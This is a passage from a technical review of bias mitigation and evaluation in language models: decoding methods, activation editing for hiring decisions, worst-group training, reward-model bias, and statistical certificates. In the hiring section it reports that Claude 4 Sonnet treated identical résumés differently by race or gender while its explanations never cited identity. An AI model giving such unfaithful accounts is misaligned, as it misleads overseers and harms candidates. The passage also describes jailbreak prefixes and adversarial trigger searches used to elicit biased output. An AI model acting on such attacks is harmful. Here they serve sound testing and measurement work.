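where $x$ is the generated text, $g(x)$ is a property such as its sentiment, and $a(x)$ is the group it mentions. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other. Liu and colleagues showed that it is zero if each new word, given the words before it, is unrelated to the sentiment or unrelated to the group. The method therefore needs to correct only one of these at each word, and can leave more of the text as the model would have written it.

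An adversarial prompt can defeat this objective when the prompt itself names the group. Suppose a model continues a sentence about a woman with "was useless" and the same sentence about a man with "was brilliant". Neither continuation mentions a group, so $a(x)$ is the same for both, the mutual information is zero, and the method would detect no bias to correct.

Liu and colleagues therefore changed the objective to include the prompt, $c$, and proved that

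$$I(g(x);\, a(c,x)) \le I(g(x);\, a(x)) + H(a(c,x) \mid a(x)).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the group that remains when we know only which group the continuation mentions. If the two prompts in the example are equally common, the left side is 1 bit, because the sentiment completely determines the group. On the right, the first term is already 0 and the second is 1 bit. The original method minimises only the first term.

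The extended version, eLIDAO, encourages the model to name the group in its continuation. It takes the probabilities of gendered words from the same model when instructed to mention the person's gender often. Once the group appears in the text, the original method can act on it.

LIDAO and eLIDAO were both tested on 175 pairs of adversarial prompts about men and women, using GPT-2 Large and two models with about 7 billion parameters, OPT and Falcon. When the measure included the group in the prompt, eLIDAO had less bias than LIDAO in all nine combinations of model and task. On the original measure, eLIDAO was sometimes worse than no mitigation. OPT's gender gap in toxicity, multiplied by 100, was 0.8 without mitigation, 0.0 with LIDAO and 9.1 with eLIDAO. Anyone comparing the two versions must first decide whether a continuation that never names the group can count as biased. With toxic modifiers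 it clearly should, because the prompt always names the group.

### DExperts on explicit and implicit hate

DExperts, an older decoding method, uses two extra models. Its developers trained an "expert" on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. The probability of each next word $w$ is then

$$P(w) \propto P_{\text{base}}(w)\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(w)}{P_{\text{anti}}(w)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

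where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 1.5$, suppose the base model gives a slur a probability of 0.20, the expert gives it 0.01 and the anti-expert 0.16. The ratio is 1/16, so the slur's weight falls by a factor of 64. If both extra models give the word "poor" a probability of 0.05, its weight does not change, even in a sentence that blames a group's poverty on its values.

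Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, replicated DExperts with GPT-2 Small. On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, DExperts cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0%. On ToxiGen, whose statements express hate without slurs, 1.5% of the continuations were toxic. Surana and colleagues interpret this as a robustness gap between explicit and implicit hate.

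That explanation fits the formula, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. They report no ToxiGen result for GPT-2 without DExperts, so we can't tell how much the method reduced toxicity there, if at all. They also allowed continuations of 30 tokens on ToxiGen and only 20 on RealToxicityPrompts, which gave the model more chances to write something toxic. However, their scoring tool is poor at detecting implicit hate, so the true rate could be well above 1.5%.

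The longer continuations also affect their finding about speed. DExperts raised the average time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds on RealToxicityPrompts and took 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen. Surana and colleagues attribute the longer time on ToxiGen to difficult prompts needing more computation. But DExperts does the same calculation for every token, so 30 tokens should take about 3.0 seconds, and length alone explains nearly all of the increase between the two datasets.

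The tests by Liu and colleagues show more clearly that the perfect score on RealToxicityPrompts depends on the wording. They used handcrafted adversarial variants of its prompts, and on these DExperts lowered GPT-2 Large's average toxicity score only from 0.16 to 0.15.

### Missed triggers and weakened instructions

Some mitigations act only when they detect a trigger, such as a group name or a toxic word. DExperts does not correct a coded insult if its two extra models rate the words equally, the original LIDAO cannot act on a group that appears only in the prompt, and identity rewriting needs an explicit mention of the identity. Better detection would fix these failures, but a stronger correction would not. Testers can find them by recording how often the mitigation acted and comparing the bias on prompts where it acted with the bias on prompts where it did not.

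A debiasing instruction, by contrast, is present in every prompt and fails when the rest of the prompt has more influence on the model. The clearest case is the hiring tests in which bias returned after the researchers added a real company's details. The instruction to ignore identity also seems to have lost its effect when the user mentioned an internship. The warning worked in *BiasFreeBench*'s conversations, but this is weak evidence about the risk because the warning comes at the end of the query, with no text after it. A better test would place the instruction at the start and add increasing amounts of neutral text after it.

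A model may follow an instruction to avoid stereotypes and still repeat a flattering one because it does not recognise it. Lim and colleagues explain the harmful answers to positive framings this way. To check for this cause, a tester can ask the model in a new session whether the prompt contains a stereotype. If it answers no, it probably did not recognise the stereotype. If it answers yes but had accepted the stereotype in its original answer, the instruction probably lost its effect. The tester also has to include harmless prompts, because a "yes" means very little from a model like Llama 2 7B, which found bias almost everywhere.

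## Mitigation by training and editing when the wording changes

Training and editing change the model itself, so they need no instruction that the rest of a prompt could outweigh. In *BiasFreeBench*, prompts scored higher on average than four training methods, so the case for training depends largely on whether it reduces bias more reliably when the wording changes. But changes to the model can also fail under new wording. When researchers replaced words with synonyms, *BIASEDIT*'s edit of Mistral 7B created a preference for stereotypes that had hardly existed before. One likely reason is that training can change what a model writes without removing the association it learned.

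### Associations that survive debiasing

Researchers met this problem in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represented words in older language systems. One common method measured a word's gender bias by how far its numbers pointed along the line between "he" and "she", then adjusted words such as "nurse" until that measure was zero. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) used a program to sort the debiased versions of the 1,000 originally most biased words into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

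A second method trained new embeddings that put most of the gender information in a single number, which users could then drop. Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on what remained of the representations of 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the words' original bias with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for ordinary embeddings. Both methods reduced bias on the measure their developers chose, but that measure captured only part of the bias.

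Adversarial training seems harder to fool because the adversary also learns. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the first network's internal representation, and trained the first network to make those predictions fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance. They then froze the first network and trained a new classifier of the same design as the adversary.

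| Task and hidden attribute | New classifier, without adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the accuracy above chance in the first row, but only about a sixth of it for gender. The network had learned to defeat only the particular classifier it was trained against. Testers should therefore evaluate a mitigation with classifiers and prompt wordings that were not used to train it.

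These experiments show that information about the group remained, but not that the network used it. An accuracy of 56% is only slightly better than guessing. The race labels also came partly from dialect, which makes race unusually easy to detect in this data.

### Word associations in aligned models

Alignment training, which developers use to make chat models follow human values, usually reduces openly biased answers. Biased associations can remain, as they did in GPT-4 on the word test by Bai and colleagues. In their experiments, such associations predicted a model's decisions about people better than an embedding-based measure did. The bias was clearest when the model compared people instead of judging one alone. The researchers measured the link between associations and decisions by putting both tasks in one prompt, so part of that link may come from the model staying consistent with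 its earlier answer.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of alignment itself by comparing the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which had the same original training. Some of the 9,232 prompts asked how far the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Others asked the model to pair the words itself. The prompts were otherwise closely matched in length, phrasing and content.

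Alignment reduced agreement with the biased statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the pairing task, the share of answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (50% would indicate no preference). Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours when the prompt doesn't make race obvious, so whatever it learned about avoiding racial bias doesn't affect its answers.

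Two results support this explanation. When the pairing task used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's biased answers fell to 38.5%. The researchers also copied the internal representations of "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. In the aligned Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer towards colour, while in the base version the two stayed about equally likely. *Could you be wrong* (2025) studies prompts that ask a model to question its own answer. In that study, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations, which is consistent with the idea that models have relevant knowledge they don't apply.

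The same explanation makes the 91.4% harder to interpret. A model that treats "black" as a colour might pair it with "revolver" because many revolvers are dark, and with negative words because English often uses "black" negatively. Some of the measured increase may therefore not be racial bias. The difference between 91.4% and 38.5% is still a warning for testers, because the aligned model appeared heavily biased or not biased against Black people depending on how the prompt referred to race.

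Sun and colleagues then made race more prominent inside the model. They took the representations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the aligned 8B model while it did the pairing task. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, still well above 50%. The edit worked best in the early layers. They tested only their own association prompts, so it is unknown whether the edit would withstand insults or an adaptive attacker.

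### Hiring decisions with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks compared prompts and internal edits on the same task. They gave models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview the candidate. Each résumé appeared in matched versions whose names and pronouns suggested a Black or white man or woman. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups.

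Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to several paragraphs about fair hiring. In the simple test, the prompt contained little besides the instruction and the résumé. The realistic version added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, sometimes with job locations. In a further test, the researchers signalled race through membership of a college alumni network instead of through names. Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one.

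The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Negative numbers mean the model favoured white candidates.

| Model | Simple test | Meta's details | Meta's details, edited model | College cue | College cue, edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
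| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

Commercial models followed the same pattern. When the prompt included Meta's details, GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by 6.6 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 8.4 and Claude 4 Sonnet by 8.9, although all three had gaps of about one point or less in the simple test. Models also tended to favour women, usually by a smaller margin. Two of the instructions explicitly warned against favouring disadvantaged groups. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

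The simple test may have been too lenient to reveal a preference that appeared with the realistic details. Mistral selected 87% of candidates for interviews in the simple test but only 40% with Meta's details, and Gemma 3 12B's rate fell from 86% to 54%. These two models also developed the largest gaps. The other two still selected at least 80%. When a model accepts almost everyone, few decisions are close enough for a name to change them. A tester could check this explanation by making the simple prompt equally selective. Every condition included an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment can't show how much the instructions helped or whether they contributed to the preference.

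Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision reduced Gemini's average gap to 0.2 points, but the gap rose to 7.2 points when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. GPT-4o's gap was 3.8 points with the reasoning instruction and 4.6 with both instructions. Karvonen and Marks's description of the commercial models, that bias disappears with reasoning and returns when the prompt demands selectivity, therefore fits Gemini better than GPT-4o.

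Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations didn't reveal the bias either. It decided differently on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's identity, but never mentioned race or gender when explaining those decisions. In one published example, it approved Tamika Williams because her skills would transfer from government work, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government.

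### Editing the representation of race and gender

The edit that Karvonen and Marks used is called affine concept editing. It changes the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights as they are:

1. The researchers run short, invented decision scenarios about different groups through the model and average its activations for each group.
2. The difference between two groups' averages, after scaling, gives a direction that represents race or gender.
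3. They find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. At every layer and every token, the edit moves the activation to that midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

For a single direction, the edited activation is

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u.$$

Here $v$ is the original activation, $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the activation's position along it, and $b$ is the midpoint. Suppose activations average 3 along the direction for Black candidates and 1 for white candidates. The midpoint is 2, so the edit moves activations at 3.4 and 0.8 to 2. Setting both positions to zero would also make them equal, but that badly damaged the Gemma 3 models in early trials.

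The directions came from invented scenarios, while the test used real résumés, new company details and, in one case, colleges instead of names. This is good evidence that the edit can transfer to new wordings of a hiring decision. The edit also worked when the prompt combined General Motors' details with the demand for selectivity, reducing average racial gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to less than one point.

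Karvonen and Marks report that bias always stayed below 2.5%, but they averaged over the four instructions, which can cancel out opposite gaps. With one instruction, the edited Gemma 3 12B interviewed women 5.4 points more often than men, up from 3.6 points before the edit. With another, the edited Mistral favoured white candidates by 3.2 points. Each rate is based on 222 decisions, so chance may explain part of these gaps, but a worst-case claim would have to include them.

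The edit had little effect on general knowledge in most models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. But the edit did change how many candidates got interviews. With Meta's details, the edited Mistral interviewed 33% of Black candidates instead of 46%, while the rate for white candidates hardly changed. Gemma 3 12B went from interviewing 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates to 67% of both. The paper attributes such shifts mainly to the correction of bias. That is plausible for Mistral, but Gemma 3 12B also became more lenient towards both groups.

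This edit makes race less visible inside the model, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making it more visible. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the hiring test, two résumés differ only in identity, so hiding it leaves the model no basis for treating them differently. In the pairing task, "black" and "white" are the required answers, and detecting that they may refer to race could help the model avoid a stereotype. An edit that works for decisions may therefore not work for associations. Karvonen and Marks target only decisions and expect associations such as the one between nursing and gender to remain.

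The experiments included no toxic modifiers or adaptive attackers, so the edit's robustness to them is unknown. An insult can carry information about a group that lies outside the two directions the edit controls. Running the crossed design for groups and modifiers on the edited model would show whether this makes the edit less effective. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so it could not be tested on GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude.

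### RobustDebias: training on the worst group

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. A model can lower that average by improving on common kinds of text while getting worse on rare ones. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimises the loss on the group where the model does worst. The two objectives are

$$\text{average loss: } \min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta), \qquad \text{DRO: } \min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta),$$

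where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\ell_i$ is the loss on sentence $i$, and $N_g$ is the number of sentences in group $g$.

Suppose 900 training sentences have a loss of 1 and 100 sentences from a smaller group have a loss of 3, for an average of 1.2. An update that changes these losses to 0.8 and 4 lowers the average to 1.12. This is an improvement under ordinary training but not under DRO, because the worst group's loss rises from 3 to 4.

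*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) applies this idea to BERT and three related models, which predict missing words and are mostly used for tasks such as classification. The method, RobustDebias, doesn't need a list of stereotyped words. A small network sorts the training sentences into six groups based on the model's representations of them, giving extra weight to rarer types of bias. The model then trains on the sentences with the largest losses in the groups. It is unclear how strictly this targets the worst case, because the formula the method builds on uses only the group with the highest loss, while RobustDebias is described as averaging over groups.

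During training, the model had to restore a hidden word for the person, such as "dads", in sentences from HolisticBias, a large collection of templates about people. This objective rewards good predictions across different types of sentence, but doesn't directly reward treating men and women alike. A recovery test might also penalise a model for learning to restore group names. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the training reduces stereotypes.

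The next table shows results on StereoSet, where the ideal stereotype score is 50, after training on sentences about gender, race and religion.

| Model | Stereotype score, average loss | Stereotype score, RobustDebias | Language modelling score, average loss | Language modelling score, RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2 | 52.3 | 83.8 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa | 65.1 | 54.9 | 89.1 | 90.0 |
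| DistilBERT | 59.2 | 53.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| ALBERT | 62.4 | 55.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 |

RobustDebias scored closer to 50 than average-loss training in every case, without reducing language ability. It did reduce language ability in some other settings. For example, when the training data also included larger numbers of sentences about body type, age and ability, ALBERT's language modelling score was 88.5 with RobustDebias and 90.6 with average loss.

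Gandhi and colleagues don't report scores for the models before fine-tuning. They argue that average-loss training on sentences about social groups tends to increase bias, and it may have done so here, so the table can't show how much less biased the models became than the originals. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of its runs, with the main text describing a single training run for each method and the appendix describing averages over five. Small differences between methods therefore deserve little weight.

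RobustDebias compares less favourably with other debiasing methods than the paper suggests. On CrowS-Pairs, another set of paired sentences with an ideal score of 50, it scored 56.7 for race in BERT, the furthest from 50 of the five methods compared. The paper nevertheless describes it as best or second best for both gender and race. It did have the best race score on SEAT, which measures associations between sentence representations.

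BERT's results also depended on which other types of bias were in the training data. With RobustDebias, its CrowS-Pairs score for religion was 50.9 after training on only the three types of bias that the benchmarks measure, but 62.9 after the three larger categories were added. Average-loss training on all six scored 66.7, so RobustDebias still helped, but much less than the first result suggests.

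"Robust" in the method's name refers to the mixture of groups in the training data. DRO protects against bad results on those groups, which don't include insults absent from training. Gandhi and colleagues did not test reworded prompts, toxic modifiers, adaptive attackers or chat models, so the method's performance in these cases is unknown.

### How reinforcement learning widens group differences

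Most chat models go through reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores their answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reward models learn from people's preferences between answers. Demir and colleagues wanted to know why this training widened the differences in answer quality between demographic groups. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention anyone's demographic group, so that it would begin with as little group-specific behaviour as possible.

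The researchers traced part of the cause to the reward model. Given the same answer under two versions of a prompt, it scored the white version higher in 69.0% of comparisons and the male version higher in 73.8%. This preference doesn't affect training by itself, because the standard method they used, GRPO, compares only answers to the same prompt. The reward model also had a smaller preference for answers that the language model had written for the version being scored. This did more damage, because training then rewarded the language model for tailoring its answers to race and gender even when neither mattered.

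In one example, a user wanted to help a grandmother choose a plan under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. When the user described her as black, a model given standard training replied that this "requires culturally competent, patient-centered support" and recommended searching for a Black Medicare navigator. It gave more general advice for a white grandmother. A model trained with the researchers' preferred mitigation began both answers almost identically.

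### Matching rewards across paired prompts

Reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so their scores for different prompts don't share a scale. A one-point gap between the two versions of a prompt might reflect the prompts instead of the answers. Making the average reward equal for both versions is therefore a simple but unreliable remedy.

Demir and colleagues solve this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let $x$ be a prompt about a woman and $x'$ the same prompt about a man, with answers $y$ and $y'$. The function $\tau$ swaps the gendered words in an answer, and $r$ is the reward. Their method, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, adds a penalty based on

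$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the answers that the model might give.

The first bracket compares the average score of the answers written for the woman with that of the man's answers rewritten to be about her, both scored under her prompt. The second reverses the roles. If the woman's answers average 6.0 under her prompt and the man's rewritten answers average 5.2, and the corresponding averages under his prompt are 5.5 and 5.0, the penalty is ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.5², or 0.445. If the reward model scored every answer under the woman's prompt two points higher, both averages in the first bracket would rise by two and the penalty would stay the same.

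The penalty compares only average rewards. A model could recommend different careers to a man and a woman and incur no penalty if the reward model scored both answers equally. The researchers accept some looseness because a stricter method, which made the model's word-by-word probabilities match under both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests but gave longer answers that diverged between the two prompts. In one example, both answers about saving money began by stating that race was irrelevant, but the one for a Black user went on to recommend Black-owned financial organisations and Black mentors.

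### Results, and answers that should differ

Three judge models rated the open-ended answers for differences in substance, tone, assumed ability and unrequested remarks about identity. Standard training received the lowest ratings on all four, and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching received the highest overall. Both reached similar rewards on prompts that mentioned no group, so the mitigation kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The paper presents most of these results as graphs, with few exact figures. The judges agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.26 on pairs whose answers should match, although averaging over many answers reduces this noise.

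The results again depended on the test. After standard training, the model was more accurate and less biased on BBQ than the starting model, but its open-ended answers were worse on every measure of equal treatment. A developer who relied on BBQ would have concluded that standard training had reduced bias.

None of the mitigations kept the model as even-handed as it was at the start. On DiscrimEval's yes/no decisions, the gap between groups still grew, but more slowly than without them. The starting model was unhelpful, so returning to it isn't realistic.

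To check that the mitigation doesn't make a model ignore identity when it matters, Demir and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with mixed training data. They applied the penalty only to pairs whose answers should match, and trained on the remaining prompts with the ordinary reward. Judges rated whether the model used identity appropriately where it was relevant. These ratings fell under standard training but stayed close to the starting level with the mitigation. The mitigated model also used relevant identity information about as much as the model with standard training did.

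On multiple-choice questions that test difference awareness, the model with the matching penalty was less accurate than the standard model when the right answer required distinguishing between groups. In this mixed setting, its DiscrimEval gap also ended at the same level as the standard model's. The mitigation improved open-ended answers in both directions, but it did not reliably teach the model when to treat groups differently.

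Training covered only two comparisons, Black with white and female with male, and the prompts were mostly ordinary requests for help. Each model's open-ended test used held-out pairs from the same collection as its training pairs. Demir and colleagues did not attach insults to either group or let an attacker adapt to the trained model, so its robustness to insults and adaptive attacks is unknown. A reward model that gives higher scores to tailored answers when questions are polite might score answers to hostile questions quite differently. The penalty can correct only the differences that the reward model detects.

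## Estimating the risk from prompts that were not tested

Even modest lists of groups, insults and sentences make a complete test impractical. Combining the 136 castes and communities in AMBEDKAR's test with 500 toxic modifiers and 100 sentence frames gives 6.8 million prompts, and paraphrases, translations and earlier turns of conversation multiply that number. A test of 1,000 prompts covers about 0.015% of the 6.8 million. Most of the rest are long-tail prompts, and AMBEDKAR lists long-tail attacks as an open problem.

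Test prompts written by hand will miss some harmful wordings. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace and colleagues (2019) used an automated search to find short strings that changed a model's output when added to many different texts. Sheng and colleagues (2020) used the same idea to find strings that made a model's text about a demographic group more negative or more positive. Such strings are often meaningless to a reader, so a tester who writes only sensible sentences will not try them.

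### Failure rates from random samples

A tester can still estimate the overall failure rate, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many prompts the tester draws and hardly at all on how many exist. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 prompts independently and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate were $p$, this result would have a probability of $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest rate that leaves it a 5% chance is

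$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%, or about 20,000 of the 6.8 million prompts in the grid. When a large number $n$ of prompts produces no failures, this upper limit is close to $3/n$, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million prompts would take about three million prompts without a failure.

The calculation requires the prompts to be drawn independently. A tester might pick 20 sentence frames at random and put 50 combinations of group and modifier into each, which also makes 1,000 prompts. If failures depend mainly on the frame, this test is hardly more informative than one with 20 prompts, and finding no failures in 20 prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of 14%.

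Chat models usually generate text partly at random, so a single answer also reveals little about how a model responds to a prompt. If a stereotyped answer has a 0.1% chance per sample, a tester who asks once will almost certainly miss it. In 1,000 samples, it appears at least once with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 requests for harmful help. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% led to at least one. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on single answers but reached 63.9% with repeated sampling, so the models differed in a way that single answers did not show. Judge errors may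 account for part of these increases, since a judge that wrongly labels one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by steering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

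Here $y_i$ is one of $k$ answers from the steered model, $Q$ is its probability under that model, and $P$ is its probability under the original. The judge's label $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 25 of 500 steered answers are harmful and each was 500 times less likely under the original model. Each then counts as 1/500 of a harmful answer, and the estimate is 25/500 × 1/500, or one in 10,000.

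This method, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling's results with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internals and probabilities. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

### Certificates for identity-flipped prompts

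Most tests find some failures, which calls for an interval with two ends. The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, gives one for $k$ failures in $n$ independent trials. Its lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ at 95% confidence solve

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.025.$$

The lower limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing $k$ or more failures is 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer is 2.5%. With no failures, the lower limit is zero.

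| Prompts | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% to 7.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.48% to 1.83% |

If 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.37% instead of 0.3% because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, used this interval to certify models on identity-flipped prompts. Each certificate starts from a fixed set of prompts that differ only in the group, such as a request to complete a sentence about a profession for a man and for a woman. A program then does the following:

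1. It draws a prefix at random from a defined distribution.
2. It puts the same prefix before every prompt in the set.
3. It collects the model's answers, and a bias detector labels the whole set of answers as biased or unbiased.
4. After 50 draws, it calculates an interval for the probability that a random prefix leads to unbiased answers.

Chaudhary and colleagues used three distributions of prefixes. The first consists of random tokens. The second mixes instructions from known jailbreaks and randomly changes some of the words. The third adds noise to a jailbreak's internal representation, which requires access to the model's internals.

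The next table gives the share of unbiased answers for 250 gender pairs based on BOLD, a collection of sentence openings. The last two columns are the average lower and upper limits of the certificates.

| Model | No prefix | Unmodified jailbreak | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
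| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

Without a prefix, all five models appeared almost free of bias. GPT-4 also withstood the unmodified jailbreak but did worse on random variations of it, so a tester who tried only the published version would have missed the problem. Mistral did better on the variations than on the unmodified jailbreak when tested on 48 pairs of statements about race. The unmodified jailbreak left 72.9% of its answers unbiased, while the lower and upper limits on the unbiased share for the variations averaged 85% and 99%.

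Random tokens had little effect on any of the five models, but the models may still be vulnerable to triggers of the kind Wallace and Sheng found. Effective triggers may be so rare among possible strings that 50 random draws would almost never include one.

The certificates for the best models are weak because each uses only 50 draws. Even if all 50 give unbiased answers, the lower limit is 92.9%, which allows bias in up to one case in 14. Averaging the limits across pairs also does not give a 95% interval for the average rate. The tests used 12,500 draws across 250 pairs for each model and type of prefix, enough to estimate the average rate within a much narrower range than the table shows.

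A larger sample would not correct the errors of the bias detector, which agreed with people in only 76% of cases on the gender prompts. The interval accounts for random variation in which prefixes were sampled, but not for wrong labels. Refusals also count as unbiased, and some of the good results for GPT-4, Claude and Llama came from refusals.

Chance differences between answers could also cause errors. A jailbroken model might insult men and women equally often but at random, so one answer in a pair would often be hostile while the other was not. A detector that looks for differences could then label the pair as biased. Running the same prompt twice with the same prefix would show how often this happens.

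### Writing down the distribution

Checking or reusing a certificate requires knowing exactly which prompts the tester could have drawn and how likely each one was. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a programming language for specifying this. A tester describes the possible prompts as a graph, a network of linked items. The program draws parts of the graph at random, turns them into prompts, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval from the model's responses.

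For the grid of 6.8 million prompts, the graph could contain the groups, modifiers and sentence frames. Links would connect each modifier only to the groups it can describe, and weights could make common words more likely than rare ones. A reader could see from a short program that, for example, the test never combined two insults. The language also draws each prompt independently, which prevents the mistake of reusing 20 frames and counting the results as 1,000 independent prompts.

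The earlier certificates for gender and race can be written in Lumos, but its new results concern other risks. For instance, Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one adversarial distribution, at 95% confidence. That lower bound is high enough to be informative despite the limited sample. Testers still have to choose the distribution themselves, and if they choose an unrealistic set of prompts, the result will be irrelevant even if the program and the number it produces are precise.

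### A guaranteed lower bound for one prompt

When a sample contains no failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at zero, so it can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in a million answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this problem for a single fixed prompt. It treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path.

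The program uses the model's activations to search the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. It adds the probability of each harmful answer it finds to a running total. Because the total includes only some of the harmful answers, it can never exceed the true probability of harm. If the search is poor, the total is still a valid lower bound but is less useful.

One experiment compared ordinary sampling with a tree search on a request to Llama 3.2 3B for dangerous chemical information, limiting each method to 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of zero to 5.2% for the probability of a harmful response. The tree search showed that this probability was at least 0.00004%, so the model can fail. The true rate could still be anywhere between 0.00004% and 5.2%, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

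This method assumes that once part of an answer is harmful, the whole answer is, whatever comes next. That is reasonable for dangerous instructions but not for an answer that states a stereotype and then rejects it. To use the method for bias, a tester would have to judge complete answers, which makes the search much slower. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work, so their bound doesn't cover even a paraphrase of the prompt.

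### Why an attacker falls outside a sampling bound

A sampling bound applies to an average over a particular distribution. If $D(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$ and $b(x)$ is the chance of a biased answer to it, the bounded quantity is

$$p_D = \sum_x D(x)\,b(x).$$

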